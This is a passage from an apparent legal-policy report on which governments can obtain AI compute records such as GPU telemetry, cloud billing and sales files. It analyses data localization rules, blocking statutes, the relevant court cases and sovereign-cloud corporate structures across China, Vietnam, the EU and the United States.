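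No public catalogue appears to list GPU telemetry, so a vendor that has received no notice can probably export ordinary readings from machines in China. This could change quickly for large or sensitive clusters. A draft Chinese guide to identifying important data, from January 2022, included the system configuration and network layout of critical infrastructure among its examples. Fleet Intelligence collects hostnames, private network addresses and GPU serial numbers, which together reveal much of a cluster's configuration.

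The draft guide also mentioned lists of important customers and unpublished purchases by critical infrastructure operators, because an attacker could use them to sabotage a supply chain. By that reasoning, a sales file showing which chips a Chinese power company bought is more likely to count than one listing game studios. These examples aren't binding, but they show how a regulator might justify a notice.

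China's data export rules cover the Shanghai subsidiary's own sales files and telemetry from machines in China. They have much less bearing on the Singapore neocloud's telemetry, which originates outside China and goes to California. The Shanghai engineers only view that telemetry, but their logins let China reach data that its localization rules do not cover.

### Vietnam's local-copy rule

Vietnam requires local storage but lets most foreign companies avoid it by cooperating with the police. Its new cybersecurity law took effect on 1 July 2026, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025). Article 25 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity* (2025), however, appears to require every foreign online service that processes Vietnamese users' data to store that data in Vietnam and open an office there.

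The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026), in force since 19 August, narrows this duty. Domestic companies must always store the listed data in Vietnam. A foreign company has to do so only if it works in a listed field, someone has used its service to break the cybersecurity law, and it has failed to comply properly with three written requests within six months. The minister of public security then issues a decision, and the company has 12 months to comply.

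The decree's list of data includes account names, times of use, card details and recent login addresses, and it counts organizations as users. It therefore covers part of a cloud provider's customer and billing files, but it does not mention GPU readings. A neocloud that only rents out GPUs could argue that it is outside the business sectors the decree lists, although one that also stores customers' data probably falls within them.

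These provisions do not require companies to delete their copies abroad, so they add Vietnam to the governments that can obtain the data without removing any others. Companies can choose the form of storage, but they must be able to retrieve the data promptly when the authorities ask. A vendor that kept an encrypted copy in Hanoi and refused to unlock it would not meet that condition. The data must also stay in Vietnam for at least 24 months, twice the default retention period in Fleet Intelligence.

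Vietnam can demand user information even when the localization duty does not apply. The ministry's cybersecurity forces can require it within 24 hours, or within three hours in an emergency that threatens national security or human life. If the Singapore neocloud rented GPUs to a laboratory in Hanoi and its service fell under the law, it would have to answer these requests while operating from Singapore. If it ignored them, Vietnam could order it to store data locally.

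### Apple's iCloud in Guizhou

Apple's transfer of its Chinese iCloud service is the best-documented case of a US company handing local data storage to a Chinese operator. Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a state-owned company, has managed mainland customers' accounts and stored their data in China since 28 February 2018, according to Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018). The Daily Star's *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears* reported Apple's statement that it had argued unsuccessfully against applying the law to iCloud. Apple decided that closing the service would leave Chinese customers with less privacy and security.

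Apple and Chinese officials found it harder to agree on where to keep the encryption keys than on where to keep the servers. A 2021 New York Times investigation, reprinted in shortened form by Business Standard, found that Apple wanted the keys in the United States and Chinese officials wanted them in China. Their first agreement left the location vague, but eight months later the keys were on their way to China. Data Center Dynamics reports that Chinese officials refused to allow the Thales devices that Apple uses to protect keys elsewhere, so Apple designed its own. The keys are now in the same buildings as the data, and state employees run the machines.

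The transfer also changed whom Chinese police have to ask for iCloud data. They previously had to go through the US legal system, according to BGR's *Apple Kowtows To China By Storing iCloud Data Locally*, but Apple's guidelines for foreign police now direct requests about mainland customers to GCBD. Apple also made GCBD the legal owner of the data, which may exempt the data from the US restriction on giving content to foreign governments. Pixel Envy's *Apple Is in a Uniquely Delicate Position* quotes a Times passage in which a person who helped create the arrangement says Apple believes this gives it "a legal shield from American law".

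There is less evidence about how the Chinese government has used its new position. The documents the Times reviewed did not show the government gaining access to the data. But the article also cited Apple's own figures, which show that the company had given Chinese authorities no iCloud content and had challenged 42 requests before the Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017. Over the next three years, it provided content in nine cases and challenged three requests. Requests that went straight to GCBD might not appear in those figures.

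Apple says it still controls the encryption keys, which weakens the argument that the data is beyond the reach of US courts. Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions* say that GCBD may access and disclose customers' data under applicable law, and that Apple companies, including the US parent, may help run the service. Under the terms, customers can also turn on Advanced Data Protection, which encrypts backups, photos and files so that the provider cannot recover them. That data would be much harder for either China or the United States to get from the companies.

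A chipmaker that stored telemetry with a Chinese partner would face the same questions about keys and staff, but it would have less need for a legal shield because most compute records are non-content data.

### What the European Union can request without localization

A state can also give itself a right to see compute records without regulating where companies store them. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires developers that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document the computing power used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. Under Article 91, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can request this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance.

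Under the EU AI Act, developers outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there who keeps a copy of the technical file for ten years. This works much like a local-copy rule for one kind of compute record. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for "systemic risk", so the Commission can learn of a large training run before it ends. The Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ training operations.

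The figures in such a file can reveal the approximate size of a cluster:

number of chips ≈ total operations / (training time × operations per second per chip × utilization).

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a developer reports 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, and its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, it used about 3,250 H100s. An analyst would have to guess that percentage and perhaps the chip model, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a third or more.

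Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. Developers can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, ask only for data that is strictly necessary and delete it once they no longer need it. But the article allows disclosure under member states' criminal law, and sharing with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements.

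Article 91 does not apply to a chipmaker or neocloud merely because it supplies the hardware. The EU's energy-efficiency law covers more of these companies. It requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, roughly 50 eight-GPU H100 servers, to report their power capacity and electricity use each year. These reports help show a site's size but do not identify its renters.

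### Does localization protect records or expose them?

Supporters of localization argue that a country's courts should decide who sees data about its companies. A local court can enforce its own order against a local custodian, and domestic police do not have to wait for help from a foreign government. If foreign staff and parent companies have no access, local storage can also protect customers from foreign orders. That protection matters to a European AI developer worried about broad US powers over non-content data.

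Opponents of data localization point out that the host state may be the main threat. Amnesty International's *When Profits Threaten Privacy* (2018) argued that GCBD, the company that operates Apple's iCloud in mainland China, would have to hand over data for criminal investigations and would have few, if any, ways to refuse. Chinese companies must also assist intelligence work. A rule requiring a local copy creates another database to secure and more administrators whom a state can pressure or a hacker can deceive.

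The case for localization depends heavily on the host state's courts. A developer can reasonably expect EU judges to enforce limits on the Commission, but there is little sign that Chinese judges would block a state security agency. Even in a country with independent courts, local storage gives little protection from foreign orders if the vendor's logins and ownership stay the same. A rule requiring a local copy usually makes compute records less confidential, because it adds a custodian without removing any.

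### The result for the example vendor under local storage

Singapore can already get its neocloud's telemetry from the neocloud. If it also required the vendor to keep a copy in Singapore, it would gain a second source, which might include location checks the neocloud never received. The United States and China would still have access through the engineers in California and Shanghai.

If Singapore banned storage outside the country, the vendor would have to move the neocloud's records out of California. China would lose its direct access only if the vendor also canceled the Shanghai logins. The United States would be harder to exclude because, even without logins in California, the parent could order a wholly owned Singapore subsidiary to send the records. An export ban might forbid the subsidiary to obey, but a US court could still hold the parent responsible for producing them.

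If China required telemetry from chips in China to be stored locally, the vendor's safest response would be to keep that telemetry in a separate database. Copying the whole database to Shanghai would give China a complete set of the Singapore neocloud's records, which it can now get only through staff logins. If the databases were separate and staff in Shanghai could not log in to the global one, China could directly reach only the records from chips in China.

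The Chinese database could also make smuggling investigations harder for the United States. If Chinese regulators classified its contents as important data, engineers in California would probably need an approved assessment before viewing them. BIS could still ask the vendor which chips were running in China, but the vendor might be unable to answer without breaking Chinese law.

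## What happens when one state demands records that another forbids a vendor to hand over?

A vendor facing conflicting orders from two governments usually obeys the one that can hurt it more. A blocking law gives the vendor an argument for refusing a foreign demand and makes complying riskier, but American and Canadian courts have ordered companies to produce records despite such laws. China, France and the EU all restrict what companies may give to foreign authorities, while the United States has almost no similar restrictions for compute records.

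### China's ban on giving stored data to foreign investigators

Article 35 of China's Data Security Law lets Chinese police demand data. Article 36 bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without official approval, according to the translation in China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) counts multinationals with operations in China among those organizations.

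Gibson Dunn (2021) notes that the article appears to cover any data stored in China, however harmless, so a list of GPU serial numbers would count. The law names no approving authority and sets out no procedure. A company that hands over data without approval risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $147,000). Global Law Office (2021) puts the maximum under the law's penalty article at 5 million yuan (about $735,000), along with suspension of business.

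Article 36 covers only data stored in China, so it misses a good deal of telemetry. Readings that go straight from a machine in Shenzhen to a database in California are stored outside China, by a company that is not an organization in China. A 2018 law on criminal judicial assistance may close part of this gap. It forbids people and organizations in China to give foreign states evidence for criminal cases without consent, wherever the evidence is. A Shanghai engineer who exported a table from the California server for US prosecutors might therefore break the 2018 law without breaking Article 36.

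### What Decrees 834 and 835 forbid

China's cabinet, the State Council, added two decrees in spring 2026. Decree 834, on supply-chain security, took effect on 31 March. Decree 835, on countering what China considers improper extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states, took effect on 7 April. The table follows the unofficial translations in two articles from the newsletter Geopolitechs, *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* and *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*.

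| Subject | Provision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering supply-chain information | Decree 834, Article 13 | Officials can act against anyone who collects information on supply chains in China in violation of other rules |
| Refusing Chinese customers | Decree 834, Article 15 | Officials can investigate and penalize foreign companies that disrupt normal transactions or discriminate against Chinese parties |
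| Complying with foreign measures | Decree 835, Article 6 | Nobody may carry out, or help carry out, a measure that China has identified as improper |
| Listing | Decree 835, Article 8 | Foreign companies that promote or take part in such a measure can lose assets, trade, visas and access to data in China |
| Prohibition orders | Decree 835, Article 13 | The Ministry of Justice can forbid compliance with the measure |
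| Damages suits | Decree 835, Article 14 | Chinese people and companies harmed by compliance can sue for losses |

Lawyers and governments disagree about how much information-gathering Decree 834 restricts. A US government advisory of 30 November 2026 warned that due diligence, audits or moving away from a single Chinese supplier could trigger penalties, according to *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026). Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) finds that Article 13 mostly repeats existing prohibitions. The firm expects it to cover unapproved audits for forced labor but not ordinary due diligence questions.

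The decree's text supports Debevoise's reading, because Article 13 applies only to collection that already violates another law or state rule. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026) points out that the decree also encourages companies to diversify their supply channels. But the other laws that Article 13 relies on include the very broad Counter-Espionage Law, so a vendor that sent an investigator to ask a Shenzhen distributor where a shipment of GPUs went would be taking a real risk on either reading.

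Decree 835 puts the Ministry of Justice in charge of identifying improper measures. The ministry considers whether a measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an adequate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's interests or those of its citizens and companies. It can also weigh "other factors". CMS's *State Council Decree 835* calls this standard deliberately broad and warns that companies will find it hard to predict which requests it covers.

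The decree allows exemptions, but Debevoise concludes that only Chinese citizens and organizations can apply, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. The example vendor's Shanghai subsidiary could therefore ask for permission to help US investigators, but its California parent could not. The application must state the facts, the reasons and the scope of the help, so the subsidiary would tell the Chinese government what the investigators were looking for.

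Both decrees give Chinese officials another way to obtain records. Under Article 12 of Decree 835, they can inspect the premises of anyone they suspect of assisting an improper measure and copy relevant material. Article 15 of Decree 834 allows similar copying during an investigation. If a vendor gave BIS a customer file, Chinese officials could copy the same file to see what the vendor had disclosed.

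### The first blocking order and two EU investigations

China's Ministry of Commerce issued the country's first blocking order on 2 May 2026, under its 2021 blocking rules rather than Decree 835. The order concerned sanctions on five Chinese companies, most of them oil refiners, which the United States had accused of taking part in trade in Iranian oil. According to Reed Smith, the order forbids Chinese citizens and organizations to recognize, enforce or comply with those US sanctions. It has little direct bearing on compute records because it was about trade and payments.

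China's Ministry of Justice has used Decree 835 twice, both times in response to demands for information. On 15 May it ruled against the European Commission's subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and on 19 August against a similar investigation of the online retailer JD.com. A ministry spokesperson complained that the EU had demanded "extensive and unnecessary" information located in China, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026).

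Neither ruling was meant to stop the EU's whole investigation. CMS reads the JD.com announcement as an attempt to limit what information leaves China, but notes that the ministry did not specify which requests were excessive. The ban on assisting may also affect suppliers and customers whom the EU asks for information. Still, in *China*, a post for the law firm Linklaters, Roberts, Zhang and Ke (2026) expect the reasoning in the Nuctech case to apply to other foreign regulators that seek documents in China without a genuine connection to the matter.

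When CMS wrote, the ministry had not publicly issued a prohibition order under Decree 835 or put any company on the decree's "Malicious Entity List", and there was no public example of an exemption.

China's use of its older tools suggests that this restraint may not last. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) counts 67 additions to the separate Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three in 2024. Roberts and colleagues describe past enforcement as "geopolitically calibrated rather than indiscriminate", so a company at the center of a dispute over AI chips could still be a target.

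### Would giving BIS location data breach Chinese law?

If BIS asks the vendor which of its chips are running in China, what happens depends mainly on where the data is and who retrieves it.

If the location records are in Shanghai, Article 36 probably forbids the vendor to hand them over without approval. BIS has its own criminal investigators, so it probably counts as a law enforcement body under the article, at least when it investigates smuggling. It is less clear whether the article covers data that a company gives to BIS's licensing staff. The vendor could copy the records to California for ordinary business reasons and let the parent answer BIS later. Chinese officials might treat that as evasion, particularly if the copying began after BIS asked.

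If the vendor's California staff retrieve records already stored there, Article 36 does not apply on its face. Decree 834 could still apply if the vendor broke another Chinese rule when it collected the readings. This risk is lower for telemetry that customers knowingly send than for a location check that the vendor runs without telling them.

Decree 835 would apply if the Ministry of Justice identified the US demand as improper, which it does not appear to have done. But the Chinese government has prepared the argument for doing so. After BIS announced its November 2026 rule on remote access, Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson calling the restrictions "long-arm jurisdiction". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry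 threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. A press statement is not a formal determination, so the vendor can probably still give BIS data held in California without breaching Decree 835, although the announcement of a formal determination could change that immediately.

### The EU's rules for personal and non-personal data

The EU protects data through two laws, one of which, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data. Under Article 48, a foreign judgment or agency decision ordering a company to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article still permits transfers on other lawful grounds. A company that transfers personal data unlawfully risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

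Article 48 protects little in compute records beyond names and individual logins. Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, matters more because it covers non-personal data. It requires cloud providers to take technical, legal and organizational steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data held in the EU, if access would conflict with EU or national law. Where no international agreement applies and compliance would risk such a conflict, a provider may hand over the data only if the foreign legal system meets these conditions:

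- The order must be specific, and the foreign system must require reasons and an account of its proportionality.
- A foreign court must be able to review the provider's objection.
- That court must have the power to consider the interests that EU or national law protects.

The provider can ask a national authority whether a demand meets the conditions, and may refuse if the authority finds that it does not or fails to reply within a month. If the provider complies, it must disclose only the minimum amount of data. It must also tell the customer beforehand, unless secrecy is necessary for a law enforcement investigation. US law gives customers no such right to notice for non-content records.

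Of the US powers, a court order under the Stored Communications Act comes closest to meeting the conditions in Article 32, because investigators have to show a judge specific facts. A grand jury subpoena normally gives no reasons, although the recipient can challenge it in court. An informal BIS request is the easiest to refuse, since no judge sees it unless BIS later goes to court to enforce a subpoena.

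Article 32 is also limited to providers of "data processing services", which broadly means cloud services. A neocloud in Frankfurt is covered, and a hosted telemetry dashboard may be, but a chipmaker's sales ledger in Dublin is not. Article 32 is closer to a procedure for resisting a demand than to a general secrecy law, because the provider must identify another EU or national law that disclosure would breach, such as trade secret protection.

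### How US courts weigh a foreign prohibition

In the leading case, *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign blocking law does not deprive an American court of the power to order a company to produce records. The case arose from the crash of a French-made aircraft in Iowa. The injured parties wanted documents from two manufacturers owned by the French state. The companies cited a 1968 French law that forbids giving commercial or technical information to foreign proceedings outside treaty channels.

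The Supreme Court told judges to consider comity case by case and listed five factors. The table applies them to a grand jury subpoena for the sales files of the example vendor's Shanghai subsidiary.

| Comity factor | Likely effect in the vendor's case |
|---|---|
| Importance of the records to the case | Favors prosecutors if the files identify a suspected smuggler |
| Specificity of the request | Favors prosecutors if they want one buyer's orders, less so if they want every sale in China |
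| Whether the information originated in the United States | Favors the vendor if Shanghai staff created the files |
| Availability of other ways to get the information | Favors the vendor if a treaty request would work or another company has a copy |
| Which state's important interests would suffer more | Prosecutors would cite national security, and the vendor would cite Chinese sovereignty and data law |

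Many courts also consider the hardship that compliance would cause and whether the company acted in good faith. This case law is especially important for compute records because the CLOUD Act's own motion to quash covers only the content of communications.

### The Chinese banks case

The closest precedent for a clash with Chinese law involves bank records. US prosecutors were investigating a Chinese company they suspected of being a front for North Korea and wanted its customer records from three Chinese banks. According to Clifford Chance's *US court ruling against Chinese banks in sanctions case* (2019), two of the banks received grand jury subpoenas in December 2017. The third, which had no US branch, received an administrative subpoena under the PATRIOT Act, a 2001 law that covers foreign banks with accounts at American ones. *Obtaining Records from a Foreign Bank*, a journal note on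 the case, explains that all three subpoenas sought records of transactions in China.

The banks argued that Chinese law allowed them to hand over the records only through the two countries' mutual legal assistance agreement. Zagaris (2019) reports that Chinese regulators had told them the same, and that the banks informed the court of a government order not to produce the records. Prosecutors replied that China had answered earlier requests under the agreement late or not at all. According to Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas* (2019), the prosecutors made no request in this case because they thought it would be futile, and the appeals court accepted that reasoning.

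The district court ordered the three banks to comply by 28 March 2019, but none did. In an order unsealed on 15 May, the judge held them in contempt and fined each $50,000 a day, though the fines were on hold during the appeal. On 30 July the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the orders. It found that the district court had not abused its discretion by enforcing the subpoenas without a treaty request, according to Justia's summary of the decision, *In re* (2019).

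The national security interest strongly influenced the 2019 decision. In a similar case in 1987, the same appeals court had refused to enforce subpoenas because of foreign law. According to JD Supra, the 2019 judges distinguished that case as a "domestic law enforcement matter", not comparable to an investigation into funding for North Korea's nuclear weapons program. Prosecutors in a chip-smuggling case would cite the 2019 decision. A vendor would answer that commercial GPU sales are further from a weapons program than North Korean finance is, though the US government justifies its chip controls largely on military grounds.

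Losing access to US dollars was a larger threat than the fines, and Zagaris notes that Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, then China's ninth largest by assets, faced that risk. The case is strong evidence of what a US court will order. However, there appears to be no public account of whether the banks eventually produced the records, so it is not strong evidence of how a Chinese company will respond.

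### OVHcloud and the Canadian police

A Canadian case involves records much closer to a cloud provider's customer and billing files. In April 2024 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained a production order for subscriber and account data linked to four network addresses. The French company OVHcloud owned the servers, which were in France, Britain and Australia.

OVHcloud objected that a 1968 French law, the one at issue in *Aérospatiale*, barred it from giving the data directly to Canadian police. Offenders risk six months in prison and an €18,000 fine. The French economy ministry supported the company's interpretation and offered to speed up a request made through the treaty between France and Canada. OVHcloud's argument was stronger than the Chinese banks' because the French government was offering to help the police get the evidence.

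The Ontario court nevertheless refused to revoke the order on 25 September 2025. The judge reasoned that OVHcloud had a virtual presence in Canada because it did business there, so the court could order it to produce data held elsewhere. OVHcloud has since applied to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for judicial review, and that court could still set the order aside. Under the same reasoning, European neoclouds that keep their servers at home but sell abroad could face similar orders.

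### The US bulk data rule

The United States also restricts data that might reach China, but its main rule concerns Americans' sensitive personal data. The Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since April 2025, covers commercial deals that would give China and five other countries, or people and companies linked to them, access to large amounts of this data. The example vendor's Shanghai subsidiary counts as linked to China because it is registered there, even though an American company owns it.

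The rule excludes data that does not relate to an individual, so it appears not to cover the serial number, power readings or location of a company's server. Some of its categories otherwise look relevant to GPUs, including combinations of hardware identifiers and network addresses, and the location of more than 1,000 US devices to within 1,000 meters. Current location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they would not meet the 1,000-meter standard either.

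The rule could apply to a cloud provider's account files if they contained names, login addresses and similar identifiers for more than 100,000 Americans. The provider would then have to follow federal security requirements before giving staff in China access. Few chipmakers or neoclouds have that many individual customers, so the vendor's Shanghai engineers can probably keep their access to the telemetry database without breaching the rule.

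### Does a blocking law protect records?

Blocking laws sometimes keep records from foreign governments for years. For more than a decade, China prevented US inspectors from fully examining the work of Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. The files and the accountants were in China, where the inspectors could not work without the government's permission. China relented in 2022 and allowed full inspections, after Congress had threatened to ban the companies from US stock exchanges.

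Fines alone often give a vendor more reason to obey the state making the demand. A US contempt fine of $50,000 a day exceeds the 5 million yuan maximum under China's Data Security Law in 15 days. But China can also threaten to suspend the vendor's business, freeze its assets and cut off its trade, which could lose the vendor far more than the fine. A vendor that earns most of its revenue in China might well resist a US order that a vendor with few Chinese customers would obey.

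A Chinese damages suit shows a third possibility, in which one state's law pushes a company to ask the other state for permission to comply. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Supply Chain Security Regime* describes how a Swiss company withheld its final payment to a Chinese engineering firm after the United States sanctioned the firm. The Chinese firm sued under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. After the court in Nanjing warned the Swiss company of the consequences of helping to enforce foreign sanctions, the company sought a US license to pay rather than defy the sanctions. The parties settled for 99.7 million yuan, about $14.7 million, according to Morgan Lewis.

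Blocking laws are most useful to a vendor when the only copy of a record is in the blocking state, local staff control it, and the demanding state has another way to get the information. They offer little protection for a record the parent company can already open at home. They can also expose local employees to penalties. Chinese officials can now impose exit bans on Chinese citizens who violate export-control rules, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). Even if the parent decides it can afford a Chinese fine, an engineer in Shanghai may be unable to leave the country.

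### The conflict facing the example vendor

Suppose US prosecutors subpoena the vendor for the Singapore neocloud's telemetry, which is stored in California, and for the Shanghai subsidiary's files on a distributor the prosecutors suspect of smuggling.

The vendor has little basis in Chinese law for withholding the telemetry. Article 36 does not cover data stored in California, and China does not appear to have declared the US demand improper. If it did, the vendor could raise the declaration in court, but a US judge would be unlikely to give it much weight in a case about an American company's records stored in the United States.

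The parent controls the Shanghai files under US law, but Chinese law forbids the subsidiary to send them to prosecutors without approval. The vendor can apply for approval, which would show the US court that it tried but would also alert the Chinese government to the investigation. If China refuses or does not answer, the court will probably order production anyway. The vendor needs US export licenses and has its headquarters in California, so it will probably comply unless China accounts for a very large share of its sales. If it complies, the subsidiary and its staff would face the Chinese penalties.

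If Chinese officers instead demand the Singapore telemetry from the Shanghai engineers, the vendor has no comparable US law to cite. The bulk data rule probably does not cover machine readings, and the Stored Communications Act limits disclosure of non-content records only when the recipient is a US government body. The vendor could invoke its confidentiality contract with the neocloud, but that is unlikely to stop a Chinese security agency.

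## Which corporate and geographic arrangements keep records out of a foreign state's reach?

Records are hardest for a foreign state to obtain when the company holding them is outside its jurisdiction, nobody within its jurisdiction can open them, and the company does not depend on chips, software or customers from that state. Storing data abroad does not by itself meet any of these conditions. A "sovereign cloud", a cloud service designed to limit foreign control, usually meets only some of them.

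### Three kinds of cloud

Schwartz (2018), in *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, sorts clouds by where the data is and who can open it. In a "data shard" cloud, software splits files into pieces and moves them among data centers in several countries. Google's cloud worked this way when a US court examined it in 2017, and only staff in the United States could retrieve the files. A "data localization" cloud keeps data in one country or region. In a "data trust" cloud, one company runs the machines, but only a second company, the trustee, can open the data.

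The same US power can give a different result in each model:

| US power | Data split across countries | Data kept in one country | Data held by a trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under the Stored Communications Act | Reaches data that US staff can open | Reaches it, but the provider can raise foreign law | The provider can argue that it lacks control and refer the request to the trustee |
| Subpoena | A court will probably treat the request as domestic | Courts disagree about records held for someone else | The provider has a stronger case for refusing |
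| Treaty request | Serves little purpose if the search counts as domestic | Goes to the country that has the data | Goes to the trustee, under local law |
| Foreign intelligence directive | Applies if US staff can open the data | Probably applies if US staff can open it, though no public ruling says so | Unlikely to compel a foreign trustee |

Schwartz wrote just after the CLOUD Act passed, and he accepts that it removed much of the difference between the models. The trustee column shows how he predicts courts would rule, and no US court appears to have tested that prediction. Microsoft, then the only company using the trustee model, supported his research.

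Schwartz's prediction is weaker for compute records than for customers' files. US courts are more willing to order a company to produce its own business records than records it keeps for someone else, and a chipmaker's sales ledger is plainly its own. Schwartz argues that a bank creates its own records when it puts customers' transactions into standard forms, while a trustee just stores what customers upload. Telemetry and invoices look more like the bank's records. He also expected courts to treat cloud providers more like banks once the providers collected detailed identity files, which BIS's November 2026 rule now pushes neoclouds to do.

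No corporate arrangement prevents spying. Schwartz notes that Executive Order 12333, which sets the framework for US foreign intelligence gathering, gives agencies broad authority to collect data stored abroad without sending anyone an order.

### Four arrangements compared

Companies have tried several degrees of separation. The table starts with the least separated.

| Arrangement | Who can log in | Who appoints the managers | Who supplies updates | Which states keep leverage |
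|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same company, foreign storage: Microsoft's ordinary cloud in France | Staff whom Microsoft authorizes | Microsoft | Microsoft | France and the United States |
| Local subsidiary: AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Staff in the EU | Amazon, as the owner | AWS, with a copy of the source code in Europe | Germany, and the United States through Amazon |
| Trustee: Microsoft Cloud Germany | T-Systems, and Microsoft under supervision | Deutsche Telekom, which owns T-Systems | Microsoft | Germany, and the United States less directly |
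| Local owner, licensed technology: S3NS in France | S3NS staff | Thales | Google, once Thales approves | France, and the United States through the software |

### Foreign storage by the same company

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to foreign authorities without French consent. He answered under oath, "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" ("No, I cannot guarantee it"). The Senate's summary of the inquiry, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, concluded that Microsoft could not assure sovereignty over the data it hosts.

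Carniaux added that such a transfer had never happened. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he said Microsoft can refuse only requests that are formally unfounded and must ask the US authorities before telling the customer. The Balsillie Papers report takes his answer to confirm that US companies must obey a valid US demand wherever the data is. That reading is fair, but the senators had asked for an absolute guarantee, which almost no company could give about any government with power over it.

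The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records sworn testimony that Microsoft, Google and AWS gave to French deputies on 13 May 2026. The deputies asked whether a company must hand over French data once a US judge has approved the request and every appeal has failed. Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, described the company's court challenges and encryption, then offered to reply in writing. Google Cloud's representative said that it cooperates with judges in every country where it operates.

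De Bilbao also said Microsoft had disclosed a private company's data once in three years. Microsoft's reports show one European case in each half of 2025, so she may have been counting only French companies. The figures cover stored content, and nothing in the testimony suggests that storing invoices or telemetry in France protects them.

### A subsidiary with local staff

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its first data centers in Germany. The service is physically and operationally separate from AWS's other clouds. Staff in Europe run it and have a full copy of the source code, so they could keep it going if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. AWS says the cloud also has its own billing and usage-metering systems. These may be its most useful feature for protecting compute records, because a provider can easily lock down customers' files while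 still sending every invoice to headquarters.

Amazon still owns the operating company, a German limited company (GmbH). Under German law, a GmbH's owners appoint its managing directors and can give them binding instructions, so a US court could order Amazon to instruct its subsidiary to send the records. The directors could reply that EU or German law forbids it, and the court would have to weigh the conflict. But US courts consider ownership as well as daily access when they assess control, so local staffing alone is unlikely to defeat the order.

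AWS told the deputies that its reported total of zero disclosures for companies and governments outside the United States also covers secret demands. Google's representative said US rules allow his company to publish only broad ranges for foreign intelligence requests, such as 0 to 500. The committee's chairman, Philippe Latombe, doubted that anyone could publish exact totals if some demands were secret. Outsiders can't check either company's figures, so AWS's record is modest evidence that its structure works.

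A local subsidiary is much more effective at keeping records from a third country than from the parent company's home country. Chinese officials, for example, have no more power over a data center in Brandenburg than over one in Virginia, provided that nobody in China can log in.

### A trustee that holds the keys

Microsoft Cloud Germany opened in 2016, with data centers in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. Microsoft built the network and supplied its software. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled physical and electronic access to customers' data and held the encryption keys. If Microsoft needed to repair something, Schwartz explains, it had to go through four steps:

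1. Microsoft asked T-Systems for access.
2. T-Systems verified the request.
3. T-Systems let Microsoft into the specific service, under supervision and only for as long as the work took.
4. T-Systems ended the access when the work was done.

T-Systems, the trustee, also answered every outside request for data. Microsoft could tell a US court that it had neither the legal right nor the technical means to produce a customer's files. US courts often ask whether a company has the "practical ability" to get a document, and Microsoft had deliberately given up that ability. Prosecutors could have turned to T-Systems instead. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, also controls T-Mobile US, one of the largest American mobile carriers, so the US government had some leverage over the group. But Deutsche Telekom's ownership of T-Mobile US would not by itself give a US court power over T-Systems.

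Microsoft stopped taking new customers for its German cloud in August 2018 and closed it in October 2021. It said that customers' needs had changed and that isolating the cloud limited its flexibility and consistency with Microsoft's other services. The German cloud also cost more and received fewer features. Microsoft replaced it with ordinary data centers in Germany, which it runs itself. The trustee model therefore failed commercially, and there is no public case in which a court overrode it to obtain records.

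A telemetry trustee would be less inconvenient for a chipmaker than Microsoft's trustee was for Microsoft's customers, because customers need their own files constantly, while a chipmaker needs a particular machine's readings mainly when something breaks. The difficulty is deciding what the trust covers. Microsoft designed its trust for customers' data, and a trust limited in that way could leave invoices and usage statistics with the provider.

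### A local owner with licensed technology

S3NS is a French cloud company that runs on Google's technology. It is controlled by Thales, a defense group whose largest shareholder is the French state. Google holds 5 percent of S3NS and has an observer's seat on the board, with no vote or veto. Google leaves each update on a secured server, called a "quarantine zone", and cannot see what happens to it afterward. Thales, which has access to the source code, decides whether to install the update. Thales has also added security layers that Google cannot enter.

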